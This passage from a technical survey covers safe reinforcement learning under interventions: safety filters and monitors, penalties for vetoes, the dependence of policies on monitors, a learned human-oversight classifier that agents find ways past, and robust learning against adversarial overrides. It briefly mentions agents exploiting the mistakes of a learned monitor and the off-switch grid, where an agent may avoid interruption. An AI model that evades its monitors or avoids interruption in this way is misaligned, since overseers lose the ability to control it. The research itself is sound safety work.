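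All four models did well at whisky and gold. GPT-5-mini averaged 47.9, and the most an agent can score without drinking the whisky is 44, so the model must have drunk it in many episodes and still reached the gold quickly. This suggests that the whisky randomised its moves less thoroughly than in the original task. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models with reinforcement learning on four other grids, but not on these two, so their results here show how models interpret an unfamiliar grid and don't test how a learning rule responds to overrides.

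*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) studies drones whose policies have a memory, and treats research on modified actions as the closest formal model of a temporary override. Memory adds a complication that the tabular proofs leave out. When the policy regains control, the action it selects next depends on both the drone's current position and what its memory retained while something else was flying the drone.

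## Training with the safety monitor in place

A robot that will always operate with a safety monitor should learn to work with it. Training the policy with the monitor running requires the designer to decide how the monitor changes a forbidden action, which action the learner stores, and whether to reduce the reward when the monitor intervenes. These choices affect how much the policy can learn from a correction and how it behaves if someone later removes the monitor.

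### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues divide the methods into three groups. Masking restricts the policy to permitted actions. Replacement lets the policy select any action, but replaces a forbidden one with a fallback, such as braking, or with a random permitted action. Projection executes the permitted action closest to the selected one, as control barrier functions do.

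Suppose the robot near the wall can drive at any speed from −1 (full reverse) to 1 metre per second, and the monitor currently permits at most 0.6:

| Method | Executed speed if the policy selects 0.5 | Executed speed if it selects 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Masking by rescaling | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Replacement with a fallback | 0.5 | 0 |
| Random replacement | 0.5 | Anything from −1 to 0.6 |
| Projection | 0.5 | 0.6 |

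Masking is easy when the policy chooses from a finite list. A Q-learner that uses masking also has to restrict the maximum in its update target to the permitted actions. Otherwise, the untested values of blocked actions could distort its estimates, as in the earlier example of a permanent veto.

For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues squeeze the full range of selections, from a_min to a_max, into the permitted range, from p_min to p_max:

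$$u = p_{\min} + (a - a_{\min})\,\frac{p_{\max}-p_{\min}}{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}$$

Their version requires both ranges to have the same centre. In the example, this narrows the permitted speeds to between −0.6 and 0.6, although reversing faster would be safe.

The methods also produce different training data. Suppose the policy's selections vary around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2. About 84 percent exceed 0.6, and projection executes all of these at 0.6, so the robot gets little experience of slower speeds. A fixed fallback concentrates the data on the fallback instead. Random replacement spreads the data evenly over the permitted speeds, which helps exploration but ignores the policy's selection.

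### How a correction can erase the learning signal

Many learners improve a policy by following the slope of a critic. Let the policy select a = μ_θ(s), where θ stands for the parameters of its network, and let the monitor execute u = φ(s,a). By the chain rule, the direction of improvement is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta\,\mu_\theta(s)\;\frac{\partial \phi(s,a)}{\partial a}\;\nabla_u Q(s,u)\Big]$$

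The middle factor measures how much the executed action changes when the selected action changes. Under projection, it is 1 for selected speeds below 0.6 and 0 for speeds above. Selecting 0.9 or 1 results in the same executed speed, 0.6, so the learner gets no signal from the difference.

This does no harm if 0.6 is the best speed. But suppose the robot has to press a button on the wall, and the best approach speed is 0.2. The return would rise if the policy slowed down enough, but a small change from 1 to 0.9 makes no difference, so the policy stays at 1. When actions have several dimensions, projection onto a flat boundary removes only the part of the signal perpendicular to the boundary. The policy can still learn to steer sideways, but not to lower its forward speed.

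Treating the monitor as part of the environment does not restore the signal, because the critic then scores selected actions, and all selected speeds above 0.6 have the same value.

Policy-gradient methods learn from comparisons between sampled actions instead. A widely used one is PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation. In their basic form, these methods follow

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\;A(s,a)\big]$$

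where the advantage A(s,a) is how much better it is to select a than to follow the policy as usual. Under projection, all speeds above 0.6 share one advantage, so the learner needs some samples below 0.6 for comparison. If the policy aims at 1 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, only about 3 samples in 100,000 fall below 0.6. With a standard deviation of 0.4, 16 percent do.

The action a in this formula must be the one the policy selected. If a learner uses the executed action instead, it treats that action as the policy's choice, and the gradient is generally wrong. Krasowski and colleagues therefore expect on-policy methods to work better with selected actions, and off-policy methods, which can learn from another controller's choices, to work better with executed actions. After a veto, a learner can also store both the executed action with its true reward and the selected action with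 a penalty.

### What a penalty for vetoes does

A penalty can restore the missing signal if it grows with the size of the correction:

$$r' = r - \kappa\,\|a - \phi(s,a)\|$$

Here κ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the penalty is now 0.4κ for selecting 1 and 0.1κ for selecting 0.7, so the policy learns to select lower speeds. Once it selects less than 0.6, the ordinary reward can guide it the rest of the way to 0.2. A fixed penalty for each veto is the same at 1 and at 0.7, so it favors permitted speeds over forbidden ones but gives the policy no direction to move among the forbidden ones.

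If the monitor leaves permitted actions unchanged, a penalty for vetoes does not lower the best achievable return. For any policy, there is a second policy that directly selects the actions the monitor would have executed for the first. Both policies move the robot in the same way, but the second never triggers a veto, so it incurs no penalty. The policies that achieve the best return with the penalty therefore need no corrections.

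This argument depends on the policy being able to select actions precisely. If a policy with Gaussian noise aims exactly at the limit of 0.6, the monitor vetoes half of its selections, so a large penalty teaches the policy to stay further from the limit than necessary.

Krasowski and colleagues compared these choices on an inverted pendulum and a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms, with ten training runs for each configuration. None of the monitored learners violated a safety limit. On the drone task, random replacement gave a higher average reward than projection or masking, and the monitor intervened less often. A penalty for vetoes gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection. With the penalty, the learners also got a higher reward than the average learner without a monitor.

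Without a penalty, projection did much worse than replacement when the learner stored only the selected action. Storing the executed action instead, or storing both, helped with projection but hurt with replacement. This pattern fits the loss of signal under projection, although the experiment did not measure gradients.

The ranking of the three methods is less certain than the benefit of the penalty. Both tasks are small, and the simple rescaling may have put masking at a disadvantage. Krasowski and colleagues also cite a driving study in which agents learned slightly faster with masking than with projection. In another study they cite, the masked policy reached the goal less often, perhaps because it had only three actions to choose from.

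### The filtered-environment theorem

Oh and colleagues' earlier theorem on permissive monitors concerns a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. An action counts as safe if the next state is certain to lie in the largest possible safe set, Ω\*.

The theorem guarantees that the robot never leaves Ω\* during training, whatever its policy selects. It also guarantees that an algorithm that converges in ordinary decision processes converges in the filtered one. Finally, a policy that is optimal in the filtered environment, run through the same filter, earns as much reward as the best policy that never risks a failure.

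The proof of the third part compares two Bellman equations. A learner behind the filter can select any action in 𝒜, whereas an ideal safe learner chooses only from the safe actions 𝒜_safe(s). Their best values satisfy

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\Big\{r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\Big\} \;=\; \max_{u\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{r(s,u)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\Big\}$$

The two sides are equal because the filter turns every selection into a safe action, and the learner can obtain any safe action by selecting it. Both sides therefore take the maximum over the same set of executed actions. With γ below 1, the Bellman equation has only one solution, so the optimal values are the same. A policy's value in the filtered environment also equals the value of its executed actions in the original one. If the learned policy falls short of the optimum by ε, the executed policy falls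 short by at most ε.

The theorem assumes that every episode starts inside Ω\*, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment and the filter do not change over time. The learning algorithm must also meet its usual conditions, such as trying every action often enough. Storing selected actions helps meet this last condition, because even if the monitor always blocks "right" beside the kerb, the learner can still select "right" and learn the value of whatever the monitor does instead.

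The assumption that the filter is perfect is the hardest to satisfy. If the filter also blocks some safe actions, the same argument shows only that the learner can match the best policy that uses permitted actions. For example, if the filter stops a robot before it reaches the button, the robot can never learn to press the button.

Oh and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a set of benchmark tasks for safe reinforcement learning. The car drove to a goal among pillars in one task and followed a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall in the other. The researchers used two of the monitor types described earlier, both with a learned fallback. The rollout-based (predictive) filter simulated up to 100 steps ahead, and the value-based filter used a network's estimate of the safety margin.

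Over five training runs per method, the rollout-based filter allowed no violations. Because its estimates contained errors, the value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either baseline. One baseline was an ordinary learner whose episodes ended after a violation. The other was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the expected number of violations but does not block actions.

Both filtered learners matched or exceeded the baselines' final returns. On the circle task, the learner with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and had the highest return, probably because fast driving often leads to the wall and the filter removed those failed attempts. There was less to gain on the goal task, where the shortest route often avoids the obstacles anyway.

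The returns are consistent with the theorem but do not prove that the policies are optimal, since the best possible safe return on these tasks is unknown. The absence of violations depends on a simulator that can look ahead at every step. Oh and colleagues chose the threshold of the value-based filter by comparing returns and violations across several settings, so the filter's results may be slightly better than they would be on a new task.

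### What happens when the monitor goes

The safety guarantee covers the policy and the monitor together. Selecting 0.6 or 1 near the wall earns the same reward in training, so training doesn't favour the policy that would be safe without the monitor. Without the monitor, a robot that selects 1 at 0.3 metres from the wall hits the wall 0.3 seconds later. As with the filters in the first section, values learned from selected actions hold only while the monitor stays in place.

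Changing the monitor after training can cause milder problems. If a policy trained with the earlier barrier function at k = 2 and then ran with k = 10, the monitor would intervene much later, and the policy would approach the wall at full speed, in states that never occurred in training. An ideal version of the new monitor would still prevent a collision, but the theorem would no longer be a reason to expect good performance.

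Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested for this kind of reliance in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents, ten per configuration, with four kinds of monitor and several ways of storing actions and penalising vetoes. They then evaluated every agent with the monitor on and off. They concluded that training with a monitor always carries a risk of dependence. PPO, the on-policy method in the study, benefited more from a monitor than the off-policy method. The most helpful monitors switched to a backup controller at the edge of a predefined safe set.

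Hamilton and colleagues also found that many published comparisons favour the safe method, for example by giving it easier starting positions or tuning only its settings. When they corrected for such differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. Any comparison in which a monitored learner beats an unmonitored one therefore warrants caution.

Penalizing vetoes reduces the risk that a policy will depend on the monitor, because a policy that never triggers a veto behaves the same with the monitor on or off, at least from the same starting positions. A low rate of vetoes in training is good evidence that the penalty worked, and a high rate is a warning that it may not have.

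*Learning When to Act* (2026) trains controllers to choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. In a pendulum experiment where the waiting time was fixed and the policy learned only the command, the monitor intervened on 80.6 percent of steps, so the pendulum's good behaviour came mostly from the monitor.

The same paper also reports a test with both the monitor and its penalty switched off. The average wait between commands fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for the pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a cart balancing a pole, and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a drone. The cart and the drone also strayed two to three times as far from their targets. The test does not show how much of these changes came from removing the monitor and how much from removing the penalty.

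### Adding a monitor to a finished policy

The opposite mismatch arises when a policy trains without a monitor and gets one only at deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* tested this in a contest between two simulated four-legged robots, in which an attacker tries to reach a line and a defender tries to stop it. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

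The paper trained one group of policies behind a learned safety filter and four others with different safety methods. It then tested those four with and without the same filter, in a tournament between all nine resulting methods. The figures are percentages of games:

| Training method | Wins, no filter | Wins, filter added | Safe games, no filter | Safe games, filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
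| Episode ends after a violation | 68.1 | 46.0 | 69.7 | 69.1 |
| Penalty for violations | 51.4 | 41.6 | 68.9 | 76.6 |
| CPO | 22.3 | 30.6 | 46.9 | 71.4 |
| Adaptive penalty | 63.0 | 49.5 | 67.6 | 75.7 |

The policies trained with the filter won 77.5 percent of their games and played 87.9 percent of them safely. Adding the filter after training made three of the other four methods safer, but three of the four also won less often. According to the paper, these policies kept selecting unsafe actions in some states, so the filter interrupted their manoeuvres. In a symmetric version of the game, where both robots attack, adding the filter after training changed win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. How much a late filter lowers the win rate therefore depends on the task.

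*Turning Safety into Competence* also extends the theorem of Oh and colleagues to two-player games. If both players have perfect filters and neither can gain by changing its policy in the filtered game, then neither can gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game. The proof again relies on a perfect filter letting every safe action through.

The result does not cover opponents willing to play unsafely, but the tournament included some. In the symmetric game, the strongest of them had a win rate 11 percentage points above its loss rate against the filtered policies, compared with 54 to 75 points against the other methods. On a real robot facing a person, the filtered policy reached the line in seven of ten attempts and lasted until time ran out in seven of ten defences. The best alternative succeeded in five attempts and six defences.

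Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, deal with two practical problems of projection. Searching for the nearest safe action is slow for a robot with many joints, and projection has no answer when every action is unsafe. FAITH trains a network to make the correction directly. For a selected action a and an executed action u, the network minimises

$$\|u-a\|^2 + \lambda\,\max\big(0,\;Q_h(s,u)+\delta\big)$$

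Q_h is a second network's estimate of the worst violation that will follow action u, even if the robot then avoids harm as well as it can. A positive value predicts a violation. δ is a safety margin, and the weight λ grows during training. If a safe action exists, the loss favours a small correction that reaches it. If none exists, a large λ trains the network to output the action with the least predicted harm. PPO trains the task policy through this filter, using only the task reward and storing the actions the policy selects.

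On a benchmark task in which a car circles inside a boundary, FAITH earned an average return of 19.2 without any violations. When the policy did not train through the filter, the return fell to 9.0 and 1.6 percent of episodes were unsafe. A new policy trained from scratch behind the finished filter earned 18.5 with no violations, so an engineer can reuse one filter for several policies. Each figure comes from three training runs.

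The benefit was much smaller on a simulated humanoid that had to keep its whole body out of a protected area. The robot stayed out in 80.4 percent of walks without a filter and in 99.95 percent with FAITH, while keeping 97 percent of its return. But adding a simpler barrier-function monitor to the same unfiltered policy after training raised the rate to 99.7 percent, with nearly the same return. When something pushed the robot at the start, it stayed safe in 85.5 percent of trials with FAITH and 84.5 percent with the best simple monitor.

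The results probably differ because the task conflicts with the monitor more often for the car than for the walking robot. The robot usually stayed clear of the protected area anyway, so a policy trained without the monitor seldom triggered it. The car earns the most reward by driving fast near a boundary, where such a policy triggers the monitor repeatedly.

### Recovery controllers that take over for several steps

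Some monitors hand control to a recovery controller until the robot is out of danger. The training data then contain long stretches that the policy did not produce. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, derived a policy gradient for such data:

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{mix}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_t \mathbb{1}[s_t\in\mathcal{R}]\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)\,G\Big]$$

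J_mix is the expected return when the policy and the recovery controller share control, and 𝓡 is the region where the policy controls the agent. The indicator 𝟙 is 1 inside 𝓡 and 0 outside, so the sum leaves out the recovery steps. The return G still includes their rewards.

The formula follows from the probability of a whole run, which is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices, the recovery controller's choices and the environment's responses. Only the probabilities of the policy's choices depend on θ, so only they remain in the gradient. The learner still accounts for future overrides, because G includes the rewards and penalties from the recovery controller's actions.

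The formula requires the takeover to depend only on the state. A monitor that vetoes particular actions doesn't meet this requirement, because the policy's selection causes the veto. Leaving out the vetoed steps would discard the evidence about which selections cause vetoes.

Importance sampling, a common alternative, reweights each recovery action by how likely the policy was to choose it. This fails when the recovery controller is deterministic, because the required ratio of probability densities does not exist. In two variants that treated recovery actions as the policy's own, the policy's loss reached about 10⁷, compared with about 10⁻³ in normal training, and most runs collapsed.

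SafeExplorer adds two further components to the gradient. It uses what the recovery controller then achieves to calculate the value of states where recovery begins, and it trains the policy to imitate successful recoveries. Daneshmand and colleagues compared it with ordinary PPO on three simulated robots, with ten training runs each. Compared with PPO, SafeExplorer reduced average falls during training from 3,899 to 15 on HalfCheetah, from 37,600 to 866 on the four-legged Ant, and from 17,458 to 830 on a model of the Go1 robot dog.

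These figures leave out the falls that occurred while the recovery controllers were learning. Counting those falls against a single training run shrinks the reductions to factors of 21, 2 and 2.8. The corrected gradient was not enough by itself. On Ant, where recovery often fails, the policy reached a reward of 222 with the corrected gradient alone and 2,698 with the complete method.

Daneshmand and colleagues also tested the policies with recovery switched off, which gives a direct measure of reliance. The table shows averages from the end of training:

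| Robot | Steps under recovery control | Return with recovery | Return without |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.0% | 4,671 | 4,670 |
| Ant | 0.0% | 2,906 | 2,912 |
| Go1 | 4.8% | 5,384 | 4,800 |

The first two policies had learned to stay inside the safe region and lost no return without recovery. The Go1 policy still needed recovery on about one step in twenty and lost 11 percent of its return without it. The policy for a fourth robot, Walker2D, lost more than half of its return.

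Daneshmand and colleagues derived a bound on this loss from the performance difference lemma. If β is the discounted share of time that the policy would spend outside the safe region on its own, and r_max is the largest possible reward per step, then

$$|J - J_{\text{mix}}| \le \frac{2\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\beta$$

where J is the return without recovery. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 10, the factor in front of β is 200,000, so the bound is far too loose to predict the actual loss. It does show that the loss disappears as the policy learns to stay inside the region.

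In a further test, they retrained SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah with Gaussian noise on every action, including those of the recovery controller. The safe region was wider than in the main experiments:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Reward | Falls in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,609 | 164 |
| 0.05 | 4,212 | 182 |
| 0.10 | 2,813 | 388 |

With noise at 0.05, the drop in reward was smaller than the usual difference between runs. At 0.10, the reward was 39 percent lower and falls more than doubled. At 0.20, the reward was 1,863 and the robot fell 1,659 times on average. The noise at that level was about as large as the recovery controller's own actions, so the controller could no longer correct the robot reliably. As in the tests with sticky actions, the noise was present throughout training, so the results do not show how a finished policy would respond to new noise.

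### A person as the monitor

A person can also act as the monitor during training, but cannot watch millions of steps. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders and colleagues (2018) had a person spend about four hours overseeing agents as they learned Atari games and blocking catastrophic moves. They then trained a classifier on the person's decisions to do the blocking for the rest of training.

When catastrophes were simple to recognise, the method prevented all of them without slowing the agent's learning. It reduced the number of more complex catastrophes but did not eliminate them, because the agent found situations where the classifier failed. This problem arises with any learned monitor whose mistakes let through actions that earn more reward, because the policy learns to repeat those actions.

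## Choosing actions on the assumption that control may be lost

A policy can learn to work with a monitor that is present during training, but designers can rarely expose it to a motor failure that happens once a year or an attacker who takes over the steering. Some learning rules therefore build an assumed override into the update target, so that the agent prepares for a loss of control it may never have experienced. These rules differ in the assumed frequency and harmfulness of the override.

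### From the worst case to a weighted one

The most pessimistic of these rules is Heger's minimax Q-learning, from 1994. An ordinary Q-learner averages over the results that an action has had, whereas Heger's rule keeps only the worst. In the form that García and Fernández give in their survey, it is

$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\Big[\hat Q(s,a),\; r + \gamma\max_b \hat Q(s',b)\Big]$$

The estimates have to start high because they can only fall. A single bad result, however rare, lowers an estimate permanently. In one of Heger's examples, two policies have expected returns of 311 and 310, plus the same later reward. In the worst case the first returns only 44 while the second still returns 310, so the minimax rule prefers the second. Giving up one point on average to avoid a possible loss of 267 seems reasonable.

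The maximum in the formula assumes that Heger's agent will choose its own next action. The agent is pessimistic about the results of actions, so its response to overrides depends on which action it stores. On the deterministic cliff grid, each executed action has only one result, so a learner that stores executed actions finds the same edge route as Q-learning. If it stores selected actions, a random move can replace any of them, so all four selections in a cell end up with the same worst result and the learned values give no basis for choosing between them.

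Gaskett tested the rule in 2003 on a cliff grid with unpredictable moves. According to García and Fernández, the agent did not reach the goal, and its extreme pessimism could do more harm than good. An agent can also fail this way on the slippery grid described earlier, where each move may go sideways, so no selection is certain to bring it closer to the goal. In the worst case it never arrives, so heading for the goal looks no better than waiting on the top row. Heger also proposed a milder criterion, which ignores very low returns if their probability is below a chosen threshold.

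Gaskett's own proposal, in *Reinforcement Learning Under Circumstances Beyond Its Control*, was β-pessimistic Q-learning. It weighs the best next action against the worst:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\Big[r + \gamma\big((1-\beta)\max_b Q(s',b) + \beta\min_b Q(s',b)\big) - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

The survey misprints this update by leaving out the final −Q(s,a). With a constant target of 8 and a step size of 0.1, each update without that term would add 0.8 to the estimate, which would grow without limit.

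The parameter β acts as the probability that the worst available action replaces the agent's choice, at the next step and every later one. With β = 0 the rule is Q-learning. García and Fernández equate β = 1 with Heger's minimax algorithm, but the formulas they give for the two differ. At β = 1 the agent expects never to control its actions again, an assumption Heger's agent does not make.

Suppose the four actions in the next state are worth 10, 8, 8 and −100. The reward is −1, γ is 0.9, the old estimate is 5 and the step size is 0.1:

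| Assumption about later actions | Value of the next state | Update target | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent always chooses (Q-learning) | 10 | 8 | 5.30 |
| 10 percent are uniformly random | 7.15 | 5.44 | 5.04 |
| β = 0.1 | −1 | −1.9 | 4.31 |
| β = 0.5 | −45 | −41.5 | 0.35 |

Random moves replace the agent's choice as often as in Gaskett's rule with β = 0.1, but a random move is the disastrous action only a quarter of the time. The rule would give the same 7.15 if β were about 0.026.

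In Gaskett's tests, β = 0.5 was about as pessimistic as Heger's rule, although the agent sometimes reached the goal. At that setting, the imagined opponent moves as often as the agent. If each of the opponent's moves can undo one step, the agent's expected progress is 1 − 2β steps per move, which is 0.8 at β = 0.1 and zero at β = 0.5.

### Several possible controllers

Gaskett's rule allows for only one kind of override, the worst possible. Klima and colleagues generalised it to any set C of controllers, one of which is the agent's own policy. If controller σ is in charge of state s with probability p(σ | s), the value of that state is

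$$V^{\kappa}(s) = \sum_{\sigma\in C} p(\sigma \mid s)\sum_a \sigma(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)$$

This is called the κ-operator. In an example with the same four values, the agent is in control 85 percent of the time, a fault picks random actions 10 percent of the time, and an attacker picks the worst action the other 5 percent. The value of the state is then 8.5 − 1.85 − 5 = 1.65.

If the only other controller is an attacker who acts with probability κ, the operator gives Gaskett's target with κ in place of β. Klima and colleagues call that version Q(κ). If the other controller chooses actions uniformly at random, the operator gives the exploration-conscious target of Shani and colleagues.

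The agent does not have to experience an attack, because the designer supplies the controllers and their probabilities. It still has to learn from experience what each action does. For example, the designer can tell the agent that somebody may turn the wheels towards the kerb, but the agent has to learn for itself that going over the kerb carries a large penalty.

Because the assumed overrides are separate from the real ones, the designer also decides which overrides the agent should try to avoid. In the off-switch grid, if the agent stores executed actions and κ is the same in every state, pressing the button does not lower the assumed rate of overrides, so the agent gains nothing from the detour. In the other grid, the agent would likewise drink the whisky unless the designer assigned a higher probability of random moves to the states after drinking. Klima and colleagues did not run these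 two tasks, but both predictions follow from the formula.

### Why the pessimistic estimates converge

The usual convergence proof for Q-learning relies on the fact that if no action value changes by more than x, the maximum action value does not either. Szepesvári and Littman noticed that the proof needs only this property of the maximum, which they call non-expansion. In their generalised decision processes, any rule with this property can replace the maximum.

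The minimum is also a non-expansion, and so is any weighted average of non-expansions. For Q(κ), a change of at most x in the action values gives

$$\text{change in } V^{\kappa} \;\le\; (1-\kappa)\,x + \kappa\,x = x$$

When γ is below 1, the errors therefore shrink towards zero, as in the earlier convergence proofs, and the updates have exactly one set of values to reach. Using this argument, Klima and colleagues proved that Q(κ) converges for any fixed κ, under the usual conditions on rewards, step sizes and exploration. They proved the same for a form of Expected Sarsa with a fixed exploration rate. If κ shrinks to zero, Q(κ) approaches the ordinary optimal values instead.

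Their experiments did not use discounting, so this proof does not cover them directly. On the cliff grid, they compared the κ-methods with Q-learning, Sarsa and Expected Sarsa in three settings: every action took effect, 10 percent of actions were random, or an attacker chose 10 percent of them. Over the first 100 episodes, the κ-methods earned the most reward, and their advantage was clearest under attack. Over 100,000 episodes, they beat Q-learning and Sarsa and did at least as well as Expected Sarsa.

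The second task, Puddle World, has more possible routes. Two agents steer one robot past puddles, one controlling its vertical movement and the other its horizontal movement. The robot loses 1 point for each move and 100 for stepping into a puddle, which also returns it to the start. The researchers trained every method without attacks and then attacked between 0.1 and 20 percent of the steps. Q(κ), with κ set to the true attack rate, did best over the whole range. Even at 0.1 percent, it learned a safer route than Q-learning did, one that stayed farther from the puddles without being longer.

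Klima and colleagues also tested κ-methods when κ didn't match the actual attack rate. They kept κ at 0.1 in training and varied the actual rate around that value. In Puddle World, the κ-methods still beat all the other methods. On the cliff grid, they did about as well as Sarsa, but Sarsa's results varied much more between runs.

### Replacing an action and blending it

An override can replace an action or only push it off course. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, modelled both possibilities as a game against an adversary who wants the return to be as low as possible. If the policy selects a and the adversary selects ā, the executed action is

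$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Probabilistic model:}\quad & a \text{ with probability } 1-\alpha,\;\; \bar a \text{ with probability } \alpha\\
\text{Noisy model:}\quad & (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar a
\end{aligned}$$

They compare the first model to a sudden push and the second to a constant force, such as extra weight on the robot.

The probabilistic model is easier to solve because only one player's action takes effect at each step. The agent's best action and its opponent's most harmful action do not depend on each other, so a deterministic policy is optimal and it doesn't matter which player commits first.

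Neither result holds in general for the noisy model. Suppose a robot has to steer past a post with a command between −1 and 1, and its reward is the absolute value of the executed command. With α = 0.5, the adversary can cancel any fixed command by choosing its opposite, leaving a reward of 0. If the robot instead tosses a coin to choose between −1 and 1, and the adversary cannot see the result, the average reward is 0.5 whatever the adversary does, so the optimal policy is random.

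For the probabilistic model, Tessler and colleagues alternate between two steps:

1. Hold the adversary's policy fixed and find the agent's best response. This is the exploration-conscious problem, with the adversary as the exploration policy.
2. Calculate the action values under the resulting mixture of policies, and let the adversary choose the lowest-valued action in each state.

Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. A slower version moves the adversary only a fraction η of the way to its new policy, which changes the factor to 1 − η + γη. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, this is 0.99. Tessler and colleagues expect the slower version to tolerate estimation errors better, which matters once neural networks replace exact calculations.

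Their deep-learning version extends DDPG with a second policy network for the adversary. One critic scores the mixture of the two policies, and training updates the agent's network to raise that score and the adversary's to lower it. The networks are not guaranteed to converge. For the noisy model, the method also searches only deterministic policies, which may not include the best one.

Tessler and colleagues chose the settings on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, by training policies with α between 0.01 and 0.2 and testing them with body masses not used in training. The probabilistic model did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. The noisy model often scored well, but its scores showed no clear relation to α. They then used α = 0.1 for both models on other robots and, in the tests, replaced some of the selected actions with random ones. On most robots, both models beat ordinary DDPG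 with and without these disturbances.

One exception was the inverted pendulum, where the probabilistic model did worse than ordinary DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings chosen on Hopper may not suit the pendulum, or that an adversary that controlled 10 percent of the moves was too strong for the agent to learn to balance the pole.

Part of the benefit may come from better exploration. With the probabilistic model, the agent beat DDPG even when the adversary was its only source of exploration noise. When the researchers kept the adversary's actions out of the training data but left them in the update, most of the benefit disappeared with the probabilistic model but remained with the noisy one. The pessimistic target alone was therefore enough only with the noisy model.

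### How much experience the planning needs

An agent that has to find both the best policy and the worst attack might seem to need much more experience than an ordinary learner. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, proved that for small problems it need not. They use the probabilistic model, in episodes of H steps. With h steps to go, the robust value is

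$$V_h(s) = (1-\alpha)\max_a Q_h(s,a) + \alpha\min_b Q_h(s,b)$$

The algorithm keeps a high and a low estimate of every action value. The agent selects the action whose high estimate is highest, and a simulated adversary selects the one whose low estimate is lowest. The adversary's action takes effect with probability α. As data accumulate, the two estimates get closer, and the gap between them limits how much less the current policy can earn than the best one. If the estimates for the starting state are 80 and 74, then with high probability the policy earns at least 74 on average against the worst adversary, and no policy could average more than 80 against it.

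With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the number of episodes that guarantees an error of at most e grows as

$$\frac{S A H^3}{e^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that matters only for larger errors. No algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning can improve on this rate in general, so allowing for the adversary does not worsen it. A second algorithm, which does not build a model of the environment, needs about H² times as many episodes, or 10,000 times as many when H is 100.

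The formula is a poor guide to training times. For the 48 cells and four actions of the cliff grid, with H = 100 and e = 1, it gives 192 million before constants. Liu and colleagues trained their algorithm on that grid and on an inverted pendulum with α = 0.2, then tested it with random moves and with a fixed adversary that always moved down the grid or pushed the cart left. Overall, the algorithm earned much more reward than a similar one without an adversary, and it learned faster than the method of Klima and colleagues. It learned on the pendulum despite a 20 percent adversary, which suggests that Tessler and colleagues' method failed there because of its training or settings.

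The algorithm must execute the action it estimates to be worst on a share α of training steps. This is acceptable in a simulator but not on a delivery robot beside a kerb. Q(κ) avoids this problem because it uses the worst action only in its calculations.

### Finding the worst disturbance without a second agent

Training an adversary takes additional computation and can make learning unstable. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, do without one. They assume that something adds a disturbance δ to each selected action, with no component of δ larger than a limit c. A special critic learns the return under the worst such disturbances:

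$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le c}\;\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\,Q_{\text{adv}}(s',a'+\delta)\Big]$$

The method approximates the minimum by starting from the selected action and taking a few gradient descent steps on the critic's value. Nie and colleagues proved that exact versions of this evaluation and the matching policy improvement converge to the policy with the highest worst-case return.

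In practice, the method trains the policy on two critics at once, an ordinary one and the pessimistic one, with a weight of 0.4 to 0.6 on the ordinary critic. When the two critics favor conflicting changes to the policy, the method removes from each change the part that directly opposes the other.

The table compares four versions of TD3, an improved form of DDPG. Each cell gives the average return with no disturbance, with random disturbances and with the strongest attack in the study:

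| Robot | TD3 | TD3 trained with random noise | Tessler and colleagues' models | Nie and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 / 5,447 / 719 | 5,330 / 4,766 / 2,130 | 705 / 439 / 56 | 6,228 / 5,793 / 2,853 |
| Walker | 3,953 / 3,925 / 740 | 3,830 / 3,790 / 1,064 | 2,616 / 2,571 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 4,713 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 2,145 / 621 | 2,887 / 2,814 / 778 | 2,865 / 2,830 / 806 | 3,618 / 3,433 / 914 |
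| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 8,985 / 2,941 | 11,167 / 10,485 / 2,902 | 1,461 / 1,390 / 676 | 12,088 / 11,036 / 3,228 |

The new method has the highest average in every column, although some of its leads under attack are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. The strongest attack still removes 54 percent of its return on Ant and about three quarters on the other three robots. On HalfCheetah, the method loses a slightly larger share of its return than ordinary TD3 does, and it scores higher under attack only because its return was higher before the attack.

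### What caution costs

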